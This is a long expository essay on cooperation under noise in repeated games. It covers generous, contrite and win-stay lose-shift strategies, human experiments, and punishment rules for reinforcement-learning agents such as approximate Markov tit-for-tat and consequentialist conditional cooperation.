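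Suppose the two data-swapping agents each run a quality check on the data they receive. The check occasionally fails good data, and neither agent sees the other's results. Each plans to cooperate until its own check fails. If A's check fails and A is confident that B is following the plan, A will conclude that the check was wrong. B doesn't know about the failure and will keep sending good data, so A does best to keep cooperating too. But if A would ignore a failed check, B can send bad data without consequences, and the plan collapses.

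Green and Porter's firms don't have this problem, although they too know a low price is no evidence of cheating. Each firm competes after a low price because it knows its rivals have seen the same price and will compete as well. The shared price lets them all switch at the same moment, which a private signal cannot do.

Wolitzky proves the point with a two-round example. The players first play a prisoner's dilemma, then a game in which both want to coordinate on the better of two outcomes. If their signals err independently, however rarely, both players defect in the first round of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would lose by switching to any other strategy. If the signals almost always agree and are almost always right, the players can cooperate in the first round.

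Economists have found several ways around this result. One is for players to defect at random now and then, so that a bad signal is evidence of defection. Another is for players to choose their responses so that the other player is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and has no need to guess what its partner saw. Wolitzky doubts how realistic this is. An indifferent player has no reason to respond to a bad signal in the required way, and a slight preference for one action could lead it to choose that action whatever the signal. Players can also announce their signals to each other, which makes the monitoring nearly public again.

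In a large anonymous population, the punishment may have to fall on everybody. Wolitzky describes a 1992 model by Kandori in which players meet random partners without learning who they are. Each player cooperates until a partner defects on it, and then defects against everyone forever. Defection spreads through the population, and if players are patient enough, this threat deters the first defection. The model has no errors, but if it did, a single accidental defection would spread in the same way.

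### How people react to erratic punishment

All these results assume that punishers follow the best available rule and calculate correctly, but people often do neither. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021) reports an online experiment with 320 people from 41 countries, in 80 groups of four. In each of 20 paid rounds, every member received 10 units of money and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. Members then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to fine them.

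In the control groups, each unit spent on punishment took exactly 3 units from its target. In the other groups, the computer drew this number at random from a range of 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6. The average was 3 in every condition, so the noise made fines less predictable without changing their expected size.

Average earnings per round fell from 10.1 units in the control groups to 5.6 in the noisiest ones. People contributed less, and the share of players who fined somebody in a given round rose from 35% to 53%. Spending on what the researchers call antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who contributed more than the punisher, rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units, while players fined the worst free-riders less often than in the control groups. Even the control groups earned barely more than the 10 units each player would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

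Revenge seems to have played a part. Players spent more on punishment after being fined in the previous round, even though they could not tell who had fined them, because the experimenters hid identities and reshuffled the order of players. Their retaliation therefore often hit someone else. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that fines that seem unfair provoke spite, which leads to more unfair fines, but they acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to identify the mechanism. Their result conflicts with earlier work, which tentatively concluded that uncertain fines make little difference.

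The experiment shows that unpredictable sanctions can make people punish more often and choose worse targets, even when the average sanction stays the same. It did not test false alarms in the formula's sense. Everybody saw the contributions accurately, so a player who fined a generous contributor had not mistaken that person for a cheat.

This experiment cannot show whether trained agents would respond as its participants did. An agent that maximises its average reward has no sense of fairness and faces the same expected fine in all four conditions, so in theory it should behave the same in each. In practice, random fines make it harder for a learning agent to estimate the expected fine for each action, and only an experiment on such agents could show what they would learn.

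## Which forms of forgiveness end the retaliation, and what do they cost?

Two tit-for-tat players stop retaliating as soon as one of them responds to a defection by cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and cooperates with a fixed probability q after the other has defected. A generous player doesn't need to know whether a defection was an accident, or whose, so the strategy works after both execution errors and misperceptions.

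### How much generosity is safe

Generosity has an upper limit because cheats benefit from it too. Suppose a patient player faces generous tit-for-tat and defects once before returning to cooperation. The defection gains T − R = 2 points. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the cheat R − S = 3 points. Cheating in this way doesn't pay if

(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

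A player who defects constantly meets cooperation in a share q of rounds and earns qT + (1 − q)P, which is 1 + 4q. That is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2. The maximum safe generosity is the smaller of these two limits,

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3,

and Boerlijst and colleagues use the same share for these payoffs. A constant defector then earns 2.33 a round.

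To find how often two generous players cooperate, let p be the long-run share of moves that are cooperative. A player intends to cooperate after every cooperative move and after a share q of defections, and noise flips the intended move with probability e. So

p = e + (1 − 2e)[p + q(1 − p)],

which gives

p = [e + (1 − 2e)q] / [1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − q)].

With q = 1/3 and e = 0.01, p is about 97%. With q = 0, the strategy is ordinary tit-for-tat, and p is 50% at any error rate. The next table shows what different levels of generosity achieve and what cheats can gain from them.

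| Share of defections forgiven | Cooperation between two such players, 1% noise | Constant defector's payoff per round | Patient cheat's net gain from one defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.40 | −0.7 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 3.00 | +0.5 |

Forgiving one defection in ten restores most of the lost cooperation. A designer who is unsure of the other side's payoffs can therefore set the forgiveness rate well below the maximum and still get most of the benefit.

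The limit on generosity is lower when partners are less patient. Retaliation comes a round after the cheating, so a partner with discount factor γ gives it less weight, and the limit falls to 1 − (T − R)/[γ(R − S)]. The limit is 0.26 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 2/3, where ordinary tit-for-tat only just deters cheating.

Generosity also makes the threat of retaliation more believable. A patient tit-for-tat player loses by retaliating against a copy of itself, but when both players use the maximum generosity, they strike back just rarely enough that a player who retaliates breaks even.

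### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

Contrite tit-for-tat ends the dispute without relying on chance. It uses an idea from Robert Sugden's 1986 book on the evolution of rights and cooperation, in which each player is in either good or bad standing. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless the defection is justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and the other was not. Contrite tit-for-tat defects when doing so is justified and otherwise cooperates.

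The table follows two contrite players after A defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | Standing after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (accident) | C | A bad, B good |
| 2 | C | D (justified) | Both good |
| 3 | C | C | Both good |

A is in bad standing, so it cooperates in round 2, which restores its good standing. B's defection in the same round is justified, so A does not retaliate. Both players are cooperating again two rounds after the accident.

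*Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* (Gevers, 2020) describes how a program can follow the rule with three internal states. A content player cooperates. If only the other player defects, the content player becomes provoked and defects until the other cooperates. If only the content player defects, it becomes contrite and tries to cooperate until one of its cooperative moves goes through, since noise can turn these attempts into defections too.

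Deliberate cheats gain no more against contrite tit-for-tat than against ordinary tit-for-tat. A constant defector earns 5 once and then 1 a round against either. A player who defects once and then makes amends earns 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so contrite tit-for-tat also deters a single defection when γ is at least 2/3.

The punishments are easier to carry out than tit-for-tat's, since B earns 5 by punishing and would earn only 3 by cooperating. A also has reason to accept the punishment whenever γ is above 1/3. If it cooperates in round 2, it earns 0 and then 3, whereas if it defects again, it earns 1 and then the postponed 0. Robert Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that when players sometimes err, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history.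 Both a modified tit-for-tat and constant defection meet this condition, so the proof doesn't imply that a population of defectors will learn to cooperate.

Contrition fails when the accident is a misperception. In the next table, B misreads A's cooperation in round 1 as a defection.

| Round | A | B | Standing as A sees it | Standing as B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both good | A bad |
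| 2 | C | D | B bad | Both good |
| 3 | D | C | Both good | A bad |
| 4 | C | D | B bad | Both good |

Each player counts all its own defections as justified and the other's as unjustified, so the two take turns defecting until another error interrupts them.

Whether contrition works also depends on the partner. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, a contrite player can repair its own slips by accepting the one retaliation, which ends the dispute. But if the tit-for-tat player slips, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player copies the punishment, and the two begin taking turns retaliating. A generous player can end a dispute with a tit-for-tat player no matter which of them started it.

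### Changing course after a bad result

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0, regardless of who was to blame. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

Suppose A defects by accident while B cooperates. A earned 5, so it defects again. B earned 0, so it switches to defection. Both now earn 1, so both switch, and they are cooperating again in the third round. Suppose instead that B misreads A's cooperation as a defection and works out its own payoff from the move it thinks it saw. B thinks it earned 0, so it defects in the next round. A earns 0 in that round and switches to defection, while B earns 5 and continues to defect. The resulting round of mutual defection makes both switch back to cooperation, even though they disagree about who defected first.

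Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a constant defector. It earns 0 when it cooperates and switches to defection, then earns 1 and switches back, so it cooperates every second round. It averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3.

That average of 3 is what the defector could have earned by cooperating. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable only if T + γP < R + γR, because a player who defects once against it earns T and then P instead of R twice. In the limit of very patient players, the condition becomes 2R > T + P. With the payoffs used here, both sides equal 6, so the condition only just fails. If the reward R were slightly higher, at 3.1, win-stay, lose-shift would deter any player with γ above about 0.90.

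Errors make defection slightly more profitable relative to cooperation. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports that, at an error rate of 0.1%, two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2.995 each, while a constant defector playing against one of them earns 2.999. Defectors therefore spread in a mixed population of the two types, although their advantage over a cooperative majority is tiny.

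*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) reports the same boundary in a model of evolving populations. Players who cooperate give up c so that the other player gains b, and successful strategies produce more copies of themselves. When win-stay, lose-shift competes with tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection, it takes over if b/c is above 2, and constant defection takes over if b/c is below 2. At b/c = 2, 2R equals T + P, as it does in the game used here. Tit-for-tat never takes over, but it helps win-stay, lose-shift by breaking up populations of defectors.

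Imhof and colleagues then added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. At b/c = 2, it made up 67% of the long-run population, with constant defectors at 30% and win-stay, lose-shift at 2%. At b/c = 2.5, win-stay, lose-shift made up 94%. In this model, win-stay, lose-shift does best of these strategies when cooperation is clearly worthwhile, but poorly when it is only marginally worthwhile.

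It also stops correcting errors when players take turns instead of moving at the same time, as Imhof and colleagues note. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found that in turn-taking games with errors, every stable cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round has to choose at random after mutual defection, and none of them is evolutionarily stable. Contrite tit-for-tat, which also keeps track of standing, avoids this problem. In the turn-taking simulations of Boerlijst and colleagues, every population settled on contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it.

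### Punishing later or for a fixed time

A lenient player waits for more than one defection before it punishes. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. When both players use tit-for-two-tats, a single accidental defection provokes no retaliation. If one player defects by accident twice in a row, the other defects once in response, and the first does not retaliate.

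But a cheat can defect against tit-for-two-tats in every second round without being punished. It earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4. Generous tit-for-tat is harder to exploit this way because a cheat can't predict which defections it will forgive.

Another approach is to punish every defection but to end the punishment after n rounds. If both players defect for n rounds after any defection and then resume cooperation, deliberate defection doesn't pay when

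T − R ≤ (R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ).

Here T − R and R − P are both 2, so the sum in brackets must be at least 1. One round of punishment is never quite enough, which is the same weakness that win-stay, lose-shift has. Two rounds are enough if γ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if γ is at least 0.54. Grim trigger, which punishes permanently, needs a γ of at least 0.5, so most of its deterrent effect comes from the first few rounds.

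Players also need a way to end the punishment at the same time. Suppose each one defects for two rounds after the first defection it sees and then cooperates. If B misreads a move, B starts punishing a round before A does. When B returns to cooperation, A is still in its second round of punishment, and B mistakes this for a new defection. B starts punishing again, then A does, and the cycle repeats unless another error breaks it.

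Boerlijst and colleagues describe a rule called prudent Pavlov that avoids this trap. It behaves like win-stay, lose-shift, but normally resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Since both players wait for mutual defection, they return to cooperation together even after a misperception. The rule is stable when γ is above 0.62, so it works with the payoffs for which ordinary win-stay, lose-shift narrowly fails. Against a constant defector, it still cooperates every third round and is exploited.

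The right length of retaliation can also depend on how much time is left. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* studies agents who can revise their plans at random moments before a deadline, with only the final plans counting. Players retaliate for a fixed fraction of the remaining time, then return to the cooperative plan whatever happened in between. The fraction has to be large enough to deter deviation, but an early mistake no longer rules out cooperation at the deadline.

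### The cost of one accident

We can compare these strategies by how many points the two players lose in total when an accident interrupts their cooperation. Together they earn 6 points a round when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects (a loss of 1), and 2 when both defect (a loss of 4).

Unconditional cooperators lose 1 point per slip, because nobody reacts to it. Contrite players lose 2, one for the slip and one for the justified punishment. With generous tit-for-tat at q = 1/3, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so one slip leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections on average, and the players lose 1 point for each. Win-stay, lose-shift players lose 5 points, 1 for the slip and 4 for the round of mutual defection. Prudent Pavlov players lose 9, because they go through another round of mutual defection.

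Imhof and colleagues derived payoffs that confirm two of these figures. At a small error rate e, unconditional cooperators average about 3 − e points each per round, and win-stay, lose-shift players about 3 − 5e. Two players together have 2e accidents per round, so a pair of unconditional cooperators loses 1 point per accident and a pair of win-stay, lose-shift players loses 5.

Tit-for-tat's loss depends on the error rate. At 1% noise, two tit-for-tat players cooperate for about 50 rounds before one defects by mistake. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, so the dispute lasts about 150 rounds before they return to it. One player defects in about 100 of those rounds and both defect in about 50, so together they lose 100 × 1 + 50 × 4 = 300 points. About three more mistakes happen during the dispute, so the joint loss is 75 points per mistake, or the 38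 per player calculated earlier.

Two grim-trigger players lose about 4 points a round, without end, once both have seen a defection.

The table also shows the payoff lost when a player misreads a cooperative move as a defection, and what a constant defector earns on average in a long game without noise. Except for tit-for-tat, these losses apply when errors are rare enough for one dispute to end before the next begins.

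| Strategy, playing a copy of itself | Joint loss per execution error | Joint loss per misperception | Constant defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 0 | 1 (alternating cheat: 4) |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 a round until another error | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 5 | 3 |
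| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | 9 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-tat, 1% noise | About 75 | About 75 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 4 a round without end | 4 a round without end | 1 |

Generous players lose less from a misperception than from a slip because a third of the time they forgive the defection they thought they saw, in which case neither player defects.

The forgiving strategies differ much less from one another than they do from tit-for-tat. At 1% noise, a contrite pair loses 0.04 points a round, a generous pair 0.06 and a win-stay, lose-shift pair 0.10, while a tit-for-tat pair loses 1.5. A designer choosing among the forgiving strategies should therefore give less weight to these losses than to the kind of error to expect and the partners the agent will meet.

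### What the tournaments found

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament with noise, which tested strategies against a range of partners. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, though it had succeeded in Axelrod's noiseless tournaments. The strategies that did well were generous, which Bendor and colleagues use to mean cooperating more than one's partner does. This is broader than forgiving a fixed share of defections.

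Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. They used tournaments, mathematical analysis and ecological simulations, in which strategies that score well become more common. By Gevers's account, their generous tit-for-tat forgave 10% of defections. It was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better when the other players had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of being exploited.

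The difference fits what happens when each strategy plays against ordinary tit-for-tat. Contrition doesn't stop the retaliation that follows a partner's mistake, so it works best when the partner can stop it, while generosity makes up for a partner that can't.

Wu and Axelrod also concluded that "Pavlov is not robust". Two years earlier, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They simulated populations of probabilistic strategies under mutation and selection, and found that win-stay, lose-shift, another name for Pavlov, seemed more robust than tit-for-tat. It corrected mistakes and also exploited unconditional cooperators. When it defects by accident against one of them, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading and making the population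 easy for defectors to exploit.

Much of this disagreement comes from which rival strategies each side considered. Nowak and Sigmund compared win-stay, lose-shift mainly with tit-for-tat, which does poorly under noise, and their strategies did not keep track of standing. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund later ran simulations with strategies that could track standing, with execution errors only and a noise level of 0.1%. They started 100 populations from constant defection, with the temptation payoff T lowered to 3.5, which favours win-stay, lose-shift. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants prevailed in 71 populations, and win-stay, lose-shift or its variants in 20. With T raised to 5.5, win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable, and the contrite family prevailed in 79.

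These results support Wu and Axelrod for the payoffs used here, and for settings where constant defectors remain common. They don't show that contrition would win under perception noise, where contrition breaks down but win-stay, lose-shift does not.

Gevers tested a larger set of strategies on a grid where agents play their neighbours, use up energy and die when they run out. More generous strategies did better in harsher conditions, but contrite ones did best when mistakes or potential defectors were more common. This student project is modest evidence, but its results match Wu and Axelrod's conclusion that the best form of forgiveness depends on who else is playing.

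### What people do when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle noise in a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They paid 384 participants, recruited at Harvard, according to their scores. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. It told players when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's.

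A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At a ratio of 4, two cooperators earned 6 points each and two defectors earned nothing. If only one player cooperated, that player lost 2 points and the defector earned 8. The researchers ran two more treatments at this ratio, one with an error rate of 1/16 and one without errors.

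At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. These figures come from the last four games of each session, after participants had time to learn.

Noise made participants more patient with a first defection. In the treatments with a ratio of 4, the researchers looked at histories in which both players had cooperated until one defected. They also measured how often a player who had started punishing returned to cooperation.

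| Error rate, benefit-to-cost ratio 4 | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Leniency was highest at the lower of the two nonzero error rates, and the researchers could not explain why. Many participants later wrote that they had cooperated after a first defection because they assumed it was an error.

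The researchers then estimated which strategies the participants used. They started with 20 candidates and found the mixture that made the observed choices most likely, allowing for occasional mistakes in following a strategy. They also calculated what each strategy would earn against that mixture. The table gives the main results for a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Expected points per game |
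|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | 23% | 21.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 20% | 29.7 |
| Two punishments after two defections in a row | 12% | 29.6 |
| Grim trigger that waits for three rounds with a defection | 11% | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 9% | 29.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 4% | 24.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 25.4 |

Lenient strategies made up about 63% of play in this treatment and earned the most among the strategies people used. Ordinary tit-for-tat earned about 2% less than the best lenient strategy. That small gap is unsurprising because the games were short and tit-for-tat rarely played against itself.

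Win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium in this treatment, but the researchers found no sign that anyone used it at this error rate, at any benefit-to-cost ratio. It would have earned about 15% less than tit-for-two-tats, partly because so many opponents always defected. In an earlier experiment by Wedekind and Milinski (1996), people seemed to use it, because participants who had exploited a cooperator rarely cooperated in the next round. But the strategy also requires cooperating after mutual defection, and Fudenberg and colleagues point out that those participants rarely did.

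Lenient players could still be exploited. A player who defected in the first round and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use. This player's advantage over the best cooperative strategy was only 0.2% at a ratio of 4, while a similar strategy had a 5.3% advantage at a ratio of 2. The participants had not found these strategies, but trained agents with many more games to learn from might find them.

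Constant defection survived at a ratio of 4 although it earned about 30% less than tit-for-two-tats. Around 16% of participants in that treatment defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had little chance to discover that cooperation paid better.

The estimates don't show how common contrition was, because contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 candidate strategies. Participants did have the information contrition requires, since they knew when their own moves had gone wrong. The estimates also covered only strategies without random choices, so the researchers checked separately whether generous tit-for-tat could explain the results. They concluded that most of the leniency came from players who looked back more than one round.

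FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. It classes the attempt as successful because the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This makes the tested effect more credible, but it doesn't separately confirm the estimated share of each strategy.

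## How do hand-built punishment rules misfire when policies are learned?

Hand-built punishment rules misfire on learned policies mainly because two agents can both be cooperating and still choose different moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, one move is labelled "defect", so a rule only has to check the label. In a game played on a grid or from screen pixels, cooperation is a long sequence of moves, and a single step to the left is usually neither cooperative nor hostile. The rule therefore needs a test for when a move counts as a defection.

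In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018, first released in 2017), Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a rule for such games called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. They tested it on Coins, a game in which a red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best if each player takes only coins of their own colour.

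Suppose a red coin lies two squares up and two to the right of the red player. Red can take any of six shortest routes to it, all equally cooperative. If the blue player has learned to expect red to go up first, it will be surprised when red goes right, although red has done nothing wrong.

### Measuring what the partner gains

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat starts with two rounds of self-play training. Each agent learns a selfish policy in the first round by maximising its own reward, and a cooperative policy in the second by maximising the sum of both players' rewards. In Coins, the selfish agents learned to grab every coin, and the cooperative agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

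In the match itself, the agent begins with its cooperative policy and checks each of its partner's moves as follows.

1. It compares the move with the one that its cooperative policy recommends for the partner. If they are the same, it records nothing.
2. If they differ, it simulates two batches of continuations. One batch starts with the partner's actual move and the other with the recommended move, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's estimated gain, or debit.
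3. It adds the debit to a running total.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold T, it works out how many rounds of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times what the partner gained. It plays selfishly for that many rounds, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

The debit at time t is D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*), where s is the situation, a is the partner's move, a* is the recommended move, and Q is the partner's expected reward if everybody cooperates afterwards. The two routes to the red coin give the same Q, so the debit is zero on average and the blue player keeps cooperating. A clumsy move that harms the punisher without helping the partner also adds nothing to the total. But a partner that steps on the wrong coin by accident gains a point and incurs the same debit as it would for a theft.

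The agent doesn't track its partner's actions during the punishment, so it can resume cooperating even if the partner hasn't cooperated first. But a partner that uses the same rule may count the punishment as a series of defections and start its own. If the partner's punishment ends later than the first, the first agent can count the remaining rounds as a new offence. Retaliation spirals are therefore still possible, though the scores in Coins suggest that they were rare or short.

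### Misfires without any added noise

For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich built a grim trigger that permanently switches to the selfish policy the first time the partner makes a move that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have made. They played each pair of strategies 1,000 times. The table gives the average total score of the strategy in the left column against each partner.

| Strategy in Coins | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Against grim trigger |
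|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| Pure defection | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| Grim trigger | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

Two grim-trigger agents score 2 each, the same as two defectors, while two copies of approximate Markov tit-for-tat score 63, close to the 68 of two pure cooperators. Ordinary differences between the learned policies set off grim trigger almost at once, even though nobody added errors to the agents' moves or observations. Even if a partner makes an unexpected move only once in a hundred, the chance of 500 moves without one is below 1%.

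A pure cooperator scores −56 against grim trigger, the same as against a defector. Grim trigger's partner therefore scores 59 points more by defecting than by cooperating, so the rule no longer deters defection. Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a partner scores 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. Two copies of this strategy score 5 points less than two pure cooperators because of the remaining false alarms, since neither copy is designed to defect unprovoked.

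The pattern was the same in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The pair does best by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. Against copies of themselves, pure cooperators averaged −1, approximate Markov tit-for-tat −2, and both grim trigger and pure defection −7.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat loses 14 points against a constant defector because it keeps returning to cooperation after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last, which would limit this loss but increase the losses from repeated false alarms.

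### Choosing the threshold and the severity

A higher threshold T tolerates larger errors in the estimated gains, but it also lets the partner steal more before being punished. If each stolen coin gains the partner 1 point, a threshold of 2 allows two thefts without punishment and a threshold of 4 allows four, by which point the victim has lost 8 points.

Doubling the threshold T nearly quadruples the time to a false alarm when errors are random, but only doubles it when they are biased upward. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With T = 2, the running total has about an even chance of crossing the threshold within 250 unexpected but harmless moves. With T = 4, this takes about 930 moves. But if every estimate is too high by 0.02 points, the total crosses a threshold of 2 after about 100 moves and a threshold of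 4 after about 200.

Raising the severity α makes cheating less attractive without changing how easily punishment is triggered. Each mistaken punishment then hurts an innocent partner more, and usually the punisher too, because both lose cooperation. Green and Porter's cartels face the same trade-off when they choose the length of a price war.

Estimates of Q can easily be biased when the agent learns them with a neural network instead of running simulations. Cooperative agents in Coins never take each other's coins, so a network trained on their games has no data on what taking one is worth. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore added a second stage of training, in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves while its partner kept cooperating. The resulting estimates were good enough to maintain cooperation, though simulations worked better.

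They also tested whether the rule could teach a partner to cooperate. A new selfish agent that trained against approximate Markov tit-for-tat in Coins learned to cooperate, while agents that trained against a pure cooperator or a pure defector learned to grab every coin. The experiment did not work in Pong because the learning algorithm was unstable under the settings the experiment required.

### Partners with a different idea of fairness

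Comparing gains solves the problem of the two routes, but it assumes that both agents agree on what cooperation should achieve. Stastny and colleagues, whose coin-collecting agents punished moves that followed another standard of fairness, measured how much this assumption matters by training agents separately and then pairing them. The pairs generally cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coins game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several reasonable ways to share the gains, performance fell a little when the agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

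Some of that loss occurred without any punishment. One of the games gives the players 4 and 1 points if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent that maximises the total insists on the first option, and an agent that cares about equality insists on the second. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat doesn't classify this disagreement as defection, so it punishes neither agent, but both still get nothing.

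Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the partner's moves fit another standard on the list. If they do, it redraws its own standard from the list at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of the standards. Cooperation improved substantially when even one of the two agents had such a list. In the game with 4 and 1 points, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

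The longer list makes the agent easier to exploit. In that game, a first player who accepts both standards gets 2 points against a partner who accepts only equality, instead of the 4 it prefers. That is still better than nothing, so accepting more standards is worthwhile for an agent that expects inflexible partners. The designer also has to write the list in advance, and the agent will still punish a fair partner whose standard is not on it.

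### Judging by one's own results

Sometimes an agent can't see its partner's moves, or simulating the consequences of each one would take too much computation. For these cases, *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes a rule based only on the agent's own reward. The agent cooperates while its total reward so far is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below.

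To set the threshold, the agent simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector. At each time t, the threshold is

T(t) = (1 − λ)L(t) + λM(t).

L(t) is a low percentile, q, of the rewards the agent has collected by time t when both players cooperate. M(t) is the average reward it has collected by time t when it cooperates with a defector. Using a low percentile allows for bad luck, differences between learned policies and unfavourable starting positions. The slack λ lowers the threshold further.

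Suppose that by some point in the game an agent with an honest partner has earned 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, while an agent with a cheating partner has earned 40. If rewards are normally distributed, the 10th percentile of honest games is about 87. A slack of 5% puts the threshold at about 85, and 6% of honest games are below it then. A slack of 20% lowers the threshold to about 78 and the share to 1%, but lets a partner cheat more before the agent punishes it.

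Peysakhovich and Lerer used the 10th percentile and a slack of 5% in an example from a game called Fishery. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side and swim to the other, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so both agents do better if both leave the young fish alone. In simulated games, an agent's reward mostly stayed above the threshold when its partner cooperated, but soon fell below it when its partner defected. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and with one another, and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

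Punishment triggered by mistake against a steady cooperator ends on its own, because selfish play raises the punisher's reward back above the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that with such a partner, the long-run average reward is the same as under full cooperation. The partner can speed up the return to cooperation by giving the punisher extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize".

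The proof doesn't cover two agents that both use the rule. If A punishes B by mistake, B's reward falls, and B may drop below its own threshold and start punishing too. When both play selfishly, each earns less than the threshold requires, so they fall further behind and neither returns to cooperation unless it gets lucky. In Pong, with a slack of 5%, the threshold for a whole game would be around −1.2, while two selfish players score −5.9 each. The published tests show no sign of this spiral, since two copies of the rule averaged 0 in Pong, but nobody pushed the agents below their thresholds.

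The rule is known to fail in the other direction when harm is rare and large. In "risky Pong", a player who concedes a point has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but after conceding six points, a victim has a 53% chance of having lost nothing. The next table compares the two games, with risky Pong lasting 1,000 time steps. The incentive columns show how much more a partner earns by cooperating than by defecting.

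| Strategy | Pong, score against a copy | Pong, incentive to cooperate | Risky Pong, score against a copy | Risky Pong, incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 0 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −12.8 |
| Pure defection | −5.9 | −18.4 | −5.8 | −22.6 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | 0 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | 2.6 | −3.6 | 2.5 |

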